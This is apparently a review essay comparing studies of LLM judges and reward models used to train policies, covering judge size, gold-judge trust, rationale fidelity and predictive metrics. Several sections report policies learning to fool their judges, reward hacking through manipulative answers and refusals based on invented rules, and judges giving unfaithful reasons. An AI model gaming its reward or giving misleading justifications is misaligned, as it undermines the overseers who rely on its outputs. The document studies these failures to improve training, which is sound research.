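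The better way to divide 12 billion parameters between policy and judge depended on whether the judge reasoned. With direct judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1,645, against 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, scoring 1,488 against 1,402. However, parameter count is a crude measure of compute, because a reasoning judge generates far more text than a direct judge of the same size.

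A judge might help because it judges accurately or because it is stronger than the policy it supervises. Wang tried to separate these explanations in the maths experiments with small Qwen2.5 policies, using pairs of runs for which they predicted different results. In one pair, the first run used a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a judge about six times its size. The second used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a judge only about five times its size, but better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If relative strength were decisive, the first policy should have taken at least as long as the second to learn to fool its judge. It took only about 26 steps to get half of the wrong solutions that its judge would originally have rejected accepted, compared with 90 steps for the second policy.

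That favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, and it fits the finding that larger judges kept helping even when they were bigger than the policy. But Wang had only 12 combinations of policy and judge, and could not formally separate the two explanations across all of them.

### How far can the gold judge be trusted?

Raychev and colleagues warn that their main result depends on the gold judge, and there are good reasons to take the warning seriously.

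The gold judge is a direct judge, so it may agree more with judges that resemble it. Raychev and colleagues describe one possible cause, which is that a fine-tuned judge may revert to the preferences of the model it was trained from when stories become unlike anything in the training data. If the gold judge and the direct judges revert to similar preferences, the ratings would partly measure how much the judges resemble each other. Raychev and colleagues could check this by comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on early and late stories from the same policies, but they have not done so.

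A second judge, Qwen3-235B, also compared 80 pairs of stories from 4-billion-parameter policies at their peaks. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 pairs. These were 17 of the 40 pairs from policies trained with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of the 40 from policies trained with 14-billion-parameter judges.

They call this inconclusive, which is fair on the question of which policies write better, but the result is more informative about the size of the lead. The gold judge's ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% in these two settings, or about 60 wins in 80. The second judge's 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, so even its upper end is only about 50 wins. Like the direct judges, the second judge is a Qwen3 model that gives its verdict directly, so any bias from shared origins or format should have favoured them. Much of the lead in the table above therefore looks specific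 to the gold judge.

The stories written by the best policies are another reason for caution. When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's policy at its peak had the same opening line. Nothing in the training discourages this, because the judge compares two stories for one prompt at a time, and an opening they share can't affect which one wins. A person who read three of these stories in a row would notice the repetition. Stories from the reasoning judge's policy repeated lines less often, though the style became more uniform under both kinds of judge.

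It is also uncertain how well any judge trained on Reddit votes can rate stories written by a model. To test this, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked them with their best scalar model, and showed 46 crowd-workers the top and bottom story for each prompt. The workers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. This preference is real but small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on votes from the same dataset. Their policies' stories probably differ more from Reddit's than GPT-4.1's do, because training pushed the policies towards whatever a judge scored highly.

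Some records of the original runs are missing as well, so the researchers can't confirm every setting. The limit on story length, for example, was either 2,048 or 1,500 tokens. According to Wang, the ICLR 2026 conference did not accept an earlier version of the paper.

### What differed between the two studies

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons, from another model family | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which does not reason, from the same family |
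| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold judge's analyses, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts only |
| Training of direct judges | Imitation of the gold judge's scores | Imitation of the gold judge's verdicts |
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Reward | Mostly scores for single answers | Comparisons of two stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, no KL penalty by default | Online DPO with β = 0.02 |
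| Answers written per run | Up to 1.2 million | About 177,000 |
| Judges whose policies the gold judge rated higher | Reasoning judges | Direct judges |

Comparing responses instead of scoring them probably isn't the cause, because Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with pairwise judges as with pointwise ones.

The task is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the newer study, reasoning judges were better than direct judges at predicting the gold judge's verdicts on stories, although Fein and colleagues had found that a judge that imitated GPT-4.1's reasoning was worse at predicting votes on stories. The task could still matter by limiting the tricks available. For example, it is not obvious how a refusal based on an invented rule would win a contest between two stories.

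Keeping the policy close to the reference model also doesn't seem to explain why direct judges did well. In DPO, a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. Raychev and colleagues varied β with a direct judge and got better results as they lowered it, with the peak rising from about 380 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. Liu and colleagues added KL penalties to a run with a direct judge, and the policy still hacked the reward. But the algorithms differ in other ways. GRPO can magnify tiny differences between scores, and the online DPO runs discarded pairs on which the judge contradicted itself.

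Run length could explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. A complete run in the creative-writing study produced about as many answers as the first 170 of the 1,200 steps in the other study. The creative-writing study's three highest-rated runs with direct judges all peaked between steps 430 and 460, at the end of the record. They might have collapsed later, as Liu and colleagues saw with direct judges. Raychev and colleagues continued some runs for longer but did not rate the later snapshots on the same scale.

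If so, the direct judges' lead was temporary. But that would not explain why policies trained with reasoning judges began to decline so early. The best candidate explanation for the early decline is how the judges were trained.

### Where the two studies agree

The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study learned by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, since this gold judge writes no analyses they could have imitated. Liu and colleagues trained two judges the same way as a side experiment, and policies hacked them much as they hacked direct judges. In both studies, reasoning judges trained only on verdicts failed to protect the policy. This is an inference from reading the two papers together, as neither team tested the other's judges. The results also differ somewhat: Liu and colleagues found these judges about as bad as direct ones, while the creative-writing study found them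 usually worse.

On this reading, the two studies seem to contradict each other only because "reasoning judge" refers to a different kind of judge in each. The judges that did well for Liu and colleagues had been trained to imitate 164,000 of the gold judge's own analyses, and Raychev and colleagues had no judge trained that way.

A further, more speculative pattern is that in each study the gold judge preferred policies trained with judges that had learned to reproduce its whole output. A direct gold judge writes only a verdict, so a direct judge trained by imitation copies all of it. A reasoning gold judge writes an analysis and a score, and only the distilled reasoning judges learned to copy both. If these judges also share the gold judge's blind spots, that would explain the refusals that gpt-oss-120b praised, and perhaps the story policy that wrote the same first line 94% of the time.

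Copying the full output isn't enough, since policies trained with the distilled 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse. Each study used only one gold judge, so any pattern that separates the two studies could be a coincidence.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to vary the gold judge and the training of the judges independently, while keeping the policy, the prompts and the algorithm the same. They could build two gold judges from one model, one that reasons and one that doesn't, and train four judges on the output of each:

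- a direct judge that imitates verdicts
- a direct judge trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts
- a reasoning judge trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts
- a reasoning judge that first imitates analyses and then goes through reinforcement learning

The direct gold judge writes no analyses, so another model would have to write analyses that end in the gold judge's verdicts. Using these would also show whether a judge benefits from the gold judge's own reasoning or from any competent reasoning. Both studies lack the second judge on the list, and without it no one can separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning.

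Both gold judges would then rate every policy, whichever of them had supplied the labels, and people would read a sample of the answers. The explanations make different predictions:

| If the main cause is | Then one should see |
|---|---|
| Reasoning itself | Both reasoning judges train better policies under either gold judge |
| Training by imitation | The judges that began with imitation do better, whether or not they reason |
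| Resemblance to the gold judge | The ranking of the same policies changes when the other gold judge rates them |
| Run length | Direct judges lead at the equivalent of 460 DPO steps and fall behind later |

The full experiment would take a lot of compute. Three runs for each of the eight judges would make 24 policy runs, half of them with reasoning judges. At the scale Liu and colleagues used, those twelve would take about 7,700 GPU-hours each, or about 92,000 in total, if the machines that serve the judge have the same GPUs as the rest. Smaller policies and judges would reduce the compute needed, but Wang's experience with 12 combinations suggests that fewer runs would leave the answer unclear.

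A much smaller test could come first. Raychev and colleagues still have stories that their policies generated at peak performance. A reasoning judge from another model family and a group of human readers could each compare 1,000 pairs of these stories. That would estimate each win rate to within about three percentage points, easily enough to distinguish the 52.5% that Qwen3-235B gave the direct judges' policies from the roughly 75% that the gold judge's ratings imply.

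## Does it matter whether the judge's reasons are sound?

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy with two judges that had nearly equal benchmark scores, and got opposite results. The judges were RRM-32B, the larger Reward Reasoning Model, and Qwen3-14B, a general model that was only prompted to judge. On a pairwise form of RewardBench 2, RRM-32B matched 88.5% of the labels and Qwen3-14B matched 87.9%. Their scores were also within a point of each other on HelpSteer3 and on PPE's human votes. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, a Qwen3-8B policy kept improving on outside benchmarks. With RRM-32B, the policy's reward also rose steadily, but its average score on those benchmarks collapsed.

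Lai and colleagues blame the reasons behind RRM-32B's verdicts. They and two other groups have trained judges on reasons as well as verdicts, and all three groups report better policies as a result. Sounder reasons may not have caused the improvement, though, because the reference reasons also gave those judges information that the comparison judges didn't receive.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

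In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The first answer sympathises and lists a few suggestions. The second explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A judge prefers the first answer because its bullet points are easy to scan, whereas the reason given in the reference rationale is its kindness. A normal benchmark marks the judge correct because the verdicts match, but a policy could earn a higher reward from this judge by adding bullet points to unkind answers.

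*Spurious correctness* is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reference reason. The *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale pass:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness}).$$

On RewardBench 2, spurious correctness (the share of correct verdicts whose rationale failed) was 36.7% for RRM-32B and 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Their fidelity scores were therefore 88.5 × 0.633 = 56.0 and 87.9 × 0.799 = 70.2. RRM-32B was 0.6 points more accurate than Qwen3-14B but scored 14.2 points lower on fidelity. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's spurious correctness was 59.0%.

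Gemini-3-Pro graded each judge's rationale by identifying the decisive factors in the reference rationale and checking whether the judge's rationale named them. It counted a vague remark, such as that one answer is more detailed, as a failure. The measure therefore penalises a judge that writes little as well as one that reasons badly.

Comparing the two judges can't show that reasons made the difference, because the judges also differ in size, base model and training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy. RRM-32B's developers had successfully used it to train a policy on exam questions. Lai and colleagues took their prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations, so RRM-32B's weakness may be confined to open-ended requests.

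### What training on verdicts alone did

A better test trains the same model with different rewards and changes nothing else. Lai and colleagues used PPO to train 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as judges. One version of each received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The R-Align version received 1 only if the verdict was correct and a second model, gpt-oss-120b, judged that its rationale matched the reference.

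| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 82.7 | 24.6 | 62.4 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 89.2 | 25.9 | 66.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 89.8 | 21.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 70.2 |
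| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 88.1 | 29.0 | 62.5 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 92.0 | 14.6 | 78.5 |

Outcome-only training made the larger model more accurate but its reasons worse. For every 100 HelpSteer3 pairs, the number of correct verdicts rose by 1.4, while the number of correct verdicts with a matching rationale fell by 4.4. The smaller model's spurious correctness (correct verdicts without a matching rationale) barely changed on either test.

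The decline is plausible because, with two answers to choose from, a shortcut that predicts the label earns the same reward as a careful comparison and takes less work. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, argues that when a judge can reach the right verdict only by checking whether each step of a solution is valid, outcome-only training favours judges that do so. That condition fits long maths solutions better than everyday requests, where length or layout often predicts which answer people prefer.

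### Did better reasons train better policies?

Lai and colleagues then used all six judges to train Qwen3-8B policies. The judge compared each new answer with one that another model had written in advance, and the policy earned +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. An answer also earned −1 if it exceeded the prepared one's length by more than 40 to 60%, depending on length, so the policy could not win simply by writing much more.

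They averaged the results over eight benchmarks. Five have answers that a program can check: two AIME competitions, GPQA, the coding test LiveCodeBench, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Language models grade the other three (WildBench, Arena-Hard-V2 and MultiChallenge). The last two columns show the two kinds separately.

| Judge that supplied the reward | All eight | Five with checkable answers | Three graded by a language model |
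|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Policies trained with R-Align's judges beat those trained with outcome-only judges by 2.1 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.3 at 14 billion. They scored higher on both kinds of benchmark, which makes it less likely that they had only learned to write answers that language models rate highly.

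On the checkable benchmarks, though, no policy did better on average than the model it started from, and R-Align only made the decline smaller. All of the net improvement came from benchmarks that a language model grades. One of these is Arena-Hard, where Liu and colleagues' manipulative policies nearly matched o3. The R-Align policies may well be better at conversation, but these scores can't establish that.

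The table also includes a result that fits the theory poorly. Outcome-only training lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's fidelity on all three preference benchmarks, by 4.4 to 7.7 points, yet the policy trained with that judge scored 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the policy trained with the untrained judge. At 8 billion parameters, fidelity rose on two benchmarks and fell slightly on the third, and the policy got slightly worse. Both policy differences are small enough to be noise. But if fidelity mattered as much as Lai and colleagues claim, the 14-billion-parameter judge's decline should have made its policy noticeably worse.

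#### The correlation with policy results

Lai and colleagues found that fidelity correlates much more strongly than label accuracy with the average score of the resulting policies. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.947 for fidelity and 0.366 for label accuracy. The corresponding figures were 0.924 and 0.382 on RewardBench 2, and 0.963 and 0.220 on PPE's human votes.

Much of that difference comes from RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but very low fidelity, and the policy trained with it collapsed. The table shows the results without RRM-32B.

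| Benchmark | Accuracy, with RRM-32B | Accuracy, without | Fidelity, with RRM-32B | Fidelity, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better on every benchmark, but accuracy is no longer a poor guide. Six judges are too few to establish that difference. With six points, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.90 with one from about 0.3 to 0.99. The six judges also come from only two base models, so they are not fully independent.

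### Matching human reasons one by one

In the same month, Alibaba's Qwen team published a similar argument with a finer measure. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 split human comments on pairs of answers in HelpSteer3 into separate points. This gave 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each.

One user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a limit of 100 characters. The human list had four points: answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and answer B left out the "in advance" message. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, as the annotators had. The reasons o3 gave included all of these points except the hashtags. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised B for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", and it never counted the characters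 in A.

*Rationale consistency* is the average share of humans' points that a judge also makes. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't count several times. The best of 19 leading models matched only about 40% of the human points.

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term normally means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals so that they won't change it. These experiments don't examine pretence, and a judge that praises emoji may simply be bad at judging.

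#### A reward for reasons

For training, they multiplied a score for the rationale by a score for the verdict. The verdict scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The rationale score is the *average precision* of the judge's ordered list of reasons,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P(k)\,m_k,$$

where $|H|$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points, and the judge's first and third reasons match. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its second and fourth reasons match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/4)/4, or 0.25. The judge therefore does better if it puts its best reasons first.

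However, the reward does not penalize reasons listed after the last match, and Wang and colleagues did not limit the length of the list during training. A judge could therefore add guesses at the end, and wrong ones would not lower its reward.

Wang and colleagues trained each of two Qwen3 models twice with GRPO, once with this reward and once with verdicts only. The 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.1 and 9.1 points on the same benchmarks. They describe the larger model's scores as state of the art, although an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had already reached 92.8% on RM-Bench.

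Part of this gain may have little to do with sound reasoning. Under outcome-only training, when all eight verdicts on a pair are right, they earn equal rewards and the judge learns nothing from that pair. The combined reward still gives the eight outputs different scores based on their reasons, so the judge learns from more of its data.

The judge's rationale consistency was 25% before training, 21% after outcome-only training and 37% after training with the combined reward. On a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs with human reasons, the corresponding figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so the combined reward mostly prevented the decline that came with outcome-only training.

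Outcome-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. The combined reward cut that share to 0.05%. That low figure partly reflects how the reference lists were made. The instructions for splitting the comments kept only points about problems, so a judge's praise can rarely match anything on the lists.

The policy test used the 30-billion-parameter judges to train a lightly instruction-tuned base model, and the resulting policies were scored on Arena-Hard-V2.

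| Policy | Hard prompts | 95% interval | Creative writing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 11.0–13.9 | 41.1 | 38.8–43.3 |
| Judge trained on verdicts only | 19.1 | 17.5–20.9 | 62.0 | 60.3–63.6 |
| Judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2 | 19.6–23.4 | 69.1 | 67.5–71.0 |

The 7-point gain in creative writing is well outside the sampling error, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap. Policy training lasted 90 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies learned their manipulation strategy sometime after step 700, so this experiment is far too short to show whether rewarding reasons prevents reward hacking. As in that study, a language model did all the scoring.

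### A replication and an independent test

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the Qwen team's method with another base model, Gemma 3 12B, and found no benefit for the policy. They also tested their own method, in which a helper model learns from human critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, then marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. The helper can do this for pairs without human comments, so the judge can learn from many more pairs.

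| How the judge learned | IFEval | AlpacaEval2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-V2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts only, 60,000 pairs | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen team's reward, 12,000 pairs | 83.5 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| EnGRICH, 60,000 pairs | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The replication trained the two judges on unequal amounts of data. The Qwen team's reward needs human comments, which only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs had, so the judge trained with it used a fifth of the data. It still came close to the outcome-only judge, which could even count in its favour. However, the table shows the trade-off developers face in practice, where verdicts are plentiful and written reasons are scarce.

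EnGRICH's result on IFEval is more encouraging because programs check the answers, for example by counting words. Its policy followed the instructions on about 18 more of the 541 prompts than the outcome-only policy did. But the helper also guided the judge towards better critiques when all the judge's sampled verdicts on a pair were wrong. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for reasons from the judge's training, its average over seven preference benchmarks fell from 70.3 to about 68, close to the outcome-only judge's 67.4. They didn't train a policy with that version, so the policy gain may come from either the reward for reasons or the helper's guidance.

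*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also tested R-Align independently, but only its verdicts. The released 8-billion-parameter judge scored 72.8% on RM-Bench, and 48.6% on JudgeBench when a verdict had to be right in both response orders. Sun, Bai and colleagues' own outcome-only judge, also built from Qwen3-8B, scored 73.5% and 48.3%. It was trained on 12,000 pairs or fewer, while Lai and colleagues trained R-Align on about 109,000. R-Align's better reasons evidently didn't make it more accurate on unfamiliar material.

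### Who decides which reason is right?

Spurious correctness depends on the reference rationales, and in *R-Align* Gemini-3-Pro wrote all of them. For HelpSteer3, it merged human annotators' comments. RewardBench 2 and PPE have only labels, so Gemini-3-Pro received the label and had to explain why the preferred answer was better. If it found no important difference between the answers, it was instructed to justify the label by tone or brevity.

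This matters most for PPE's human votes. When judging for itself, Gemini-3-Pro agreed with only 62.7% of those labels, so for more than a third of the pairs it wrote a defence of an answer it would not have chosen. A judge that chose the same answer as the human voters but gave a different reason from Gemini-3-Pro's counts as spuriously correct, even if its reason was closer to the voters' own.

Since Gemini-3-Pro also graded the matches, its low spurious correctness, between 1.6% and 5.6%, means very little. A wider bias towards Google's models seems less likely, because GPT-5 in thinking mode scored slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks.

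To check Gemini-3-Pro's grading, Lai and colleagues had people grade the rationales behind 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. Against the human grades, Gemini-3-Pro's F1 score was 0.90. If about 60% of those rationales were sound, as the overall results imply, a grader that accepted every one would have scored only 0.75. But the annotators, like Gemini-3-Pro, compared each rationale with a reference rationale. They did not check whether the reference gave the true reason for the preference, and the sample covers one judge on one benchmark.

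Wang and colleagues' references are better sourced, because people wrote the comments before any model processed them. The team inspected 93 of GPT-5's lists by hand and found them faithful to the comments. They also scored the same judges with two different grading models and got almost identical results, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. This shows that graders agree on what counts as a match, but not whether a judge should fail for giving a sound reason that no annotator mentioned.

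Lai and colleagues accept that a preference can have several valid explanations, but argue that the underlying logic must be fairly objective because the strongest models nearly always match the reference. Strong language models may also agree because they learned from similar text. On the Qwen team's human lists, where no model chose the points, the strongest models recovered less than half of them.

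Sun and colleagues use no references. They break a rationale into claims and check whether the answers support each claim, whether the claims cover the important issues, and whether together they favour the stated verdict. When two rationales reach the same correct verdict, the judge learns to prefer the one that passes these checks better. A language model still decides which issues are important, so the method relies on that model's judgement instead of a reference.

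The references also complicate the main comparison because they give the R-Align judge extra information. Through its reward, it learned what Gemini-3-Pro considered decisive in each pair, which the outcome-only judge never did. Liu and colleagues found that judges did much better when they could learn from a stronger model's analyses, and *R-Align* may show the same effect. A fairer baseline would be a judge trained first to imitate Gemini-3-Pro's rationales and then on verdicts alone. If R-Align still did better, the gain could be attributed to checking the judge's reasons during reinforcement learning.

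### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

All these methods grade what the judge writes, but the judge may have decided on another basis. Pan and colleagues separate three properties of a rationale. It is *correct* if its reasoning holds, *plausible* if it convinces a reader, and *faithful* if it describes what produced the verdict. A rationale can be correct without describing how the judge decided, or it can accurately describe bad reasoning.

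Language models' written reasoning often omits something that influenced their answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of judges that invent justifications, summarises earlier experiments in which researchers added hints to questions. The models used the hints to answer but didn't mention them in their reasoning.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes judges that write sensible criteria, then award every criterion to the answer they already favour. It proposes using a second model to decide each criterion separately, without seeing the judge's other decisions or its final verdict. The judge receives a higher reward when its decisions on the criteria agree with the second model's, so it no longer benefits from making every decision match its verdict.

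When the Qwen team rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, the judge learned to list good reasons but gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the score for the reasons by the score for the verdict fixed the mismatch, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons lead to the verdict. A judge could learn to produce good reasons and good verdicts as two separate skills.

Sun and colleagues tested whether rationales depend on the answers they describe. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, such as by removing an error, and had the judge write a new rationale. In 34.0% of cases, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B judge repeated a claim that the edit had made false. Training the judge on the quality of its reasons reduced this rate to 11.1%. For a Qwen3-8B judge, the rate fell from 30.5% to 7.3%. The rationales clearly depended more on the answers after training,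 but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that a rationale reflects how the judge decided.

Training a judge on its reasons could even make those reasons less honest. Pan and colleagues cite work by Chua and Evans in which models trained on outcomes more often acknowledged using a hint than models whose training rewarded the full written reasoning. A reward for text that looks like good reasoning favours confident, fluent explanations, whether or not they are true. Those experiments used models that answer questions, and nobody seems to have repeated them with judges.

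For training a policy, faithfulness matters less than it first appears, because the reward depends only on the verdict. A judge with invented reasons and reliable verdicts would do no harm. The danger in the bullet-point example is that the judge really does decide by bullet points. Researchers could test for that without relying on its written reasons, by giving it pairs in which the kind answer is plain text and the unkind one is a bulleted list. If judges with high spurious correctness chose the list more often than equally accurate judges with sound rationales, a judge's written reasons would be a useful warning of how a policy might exploit it.

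## Which measurements predict how well a judge will train a policy?

Benchmark accuracy predicts well how a reward model will choose among a policy's answers, but it predicts less reliably how well the model will train a policy. Nearly all the evidence on both points comes from scalar models. Developers of reasoning judges therefore have to combine several tests that take little compute with a short trial training run.

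### Benchmark scores predict selection better than training

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model performs in both of its uses. For best-of-n, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations, including maths, code and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87. The benchmark's factuality questions were the best single predictor, probably because spotting false statements helps with many kinds of request.

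RewardBench 2 reports PPO runs that trained the same Tülu model with 17 different reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and a version that Tülu's developers had trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker policies. But those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so a higher score within that range made little difference to training.

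Some reward models with even higher scores did worse. Policies improved much less when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tülu model, although both were built from the same Llama base model. They also improved less when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used for the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model and data, rather than use the finished model.

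Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that peaked early and then collapsed would look as good as one that kept improving. Their experiments also provide little evidence about reasoning judges, because the reward models the team trained for the study were all scalar and the results do not separate out judges that generate text.

### Human ratings of the trained policies

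*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PPE benchmark and had people rate policies trained with nine reward models. Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The answer it scored highest became the preferred answer in a DPO pair, and the rejected answer was drawn from the ranking. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three untrained models, without knowing which model was which.

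| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE Correctness | Human rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 61% | 1172 |

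Each rating is uncertain by about 10 points. The best policy was rated 38 points above the starting policy, which corresponds to winning 55% of votes against it. That gain still closed three quarters of the gap between the starting policy and Llama 3.1 70B, which voters rated at 1228. Four of the nine policies were no better than the starting policy, and the policy trained with the largest reward model was rated lowest.

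Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human ratings, so it would have been a poor way to choose among these reward models. The best predictor was accuracy on PPE's human votes, for which Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the ratings better than its average score did, and the correlation reached 0.80 when the score was accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, so strength in other domains doesn't make up for it. This idea is useful for reasoning judges because their gains are concentrated in maths.

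None of the nine reward models was a reasoning judge. Frick and colleagues measured how often prompted language models agreed with the human votes, and GPT-4o matched 67.7% of them, slightly more than Athene 70B's 66.6%. But they didn't train policies with those judges. They also used DPO on a fixed set of answers, which gives a policy little opportunity to exploit its reward model.

### Why equal accuracy can produce different policies

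In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B that differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as training reward models, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared a policy that optimised the training model's score with one that optimised the gold score directly.

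Reward model accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced noticeably different policies. The most accurate reward model did not reliably produce the best policy, and under PPO its policy ranked about second by a typical measure.

To see why, suppose that a reward model's score is the gold score plus random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Selecting answers by the noisy score then yields only a fraction $d$ of the apparent gain. Wen and colleagues calculate this fraction numerically, but it also has a simple formula in terms of accuracy $a$:

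$$d = \cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big).$$

A reward model with 70% accuracy would deliver 35% of its apparent gain. At 80% accuracy it would deliver 65%, and at 90% accuracy it would deliver 90%. If errors were always random in this way, a developer could predict how well a reward model would train a policy from its accuracy alone.

In the experiments, though, the gold score sometimes fell, as it had for Gao and colleagues, and random errors alone can't explain the drop. With one gold model, the score hardly dropped as the number of sampled answers increased. With another, it dropped noticeably under nearly every training model, even at similar levels of accuracy.

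How well a benchmark predicts a policy's performance also depends on which answers it pairs. Pairs of a top-ranked and a middling answer best predicted results from PPO, while pairs of a middling and a poor answer best predicted results from best-of-n. A likely reason is that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-n does, so the reward model more often has to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. A benchmark that mostly pairs good answers with obvious failures would not measure this ability.

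### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Policy training can also depend on how far apart the scores are, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove. They measure this with the *reward variance* for a prompt $x$,

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

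where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn from the policy $\pi$. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average. If every likely answer gets nearly the same reward, all these differences are close to zero and the policy hardly moves.

Suppose a policy gives four answers with equal probability, and two reward models score them as follows.

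| Answer | True quality | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
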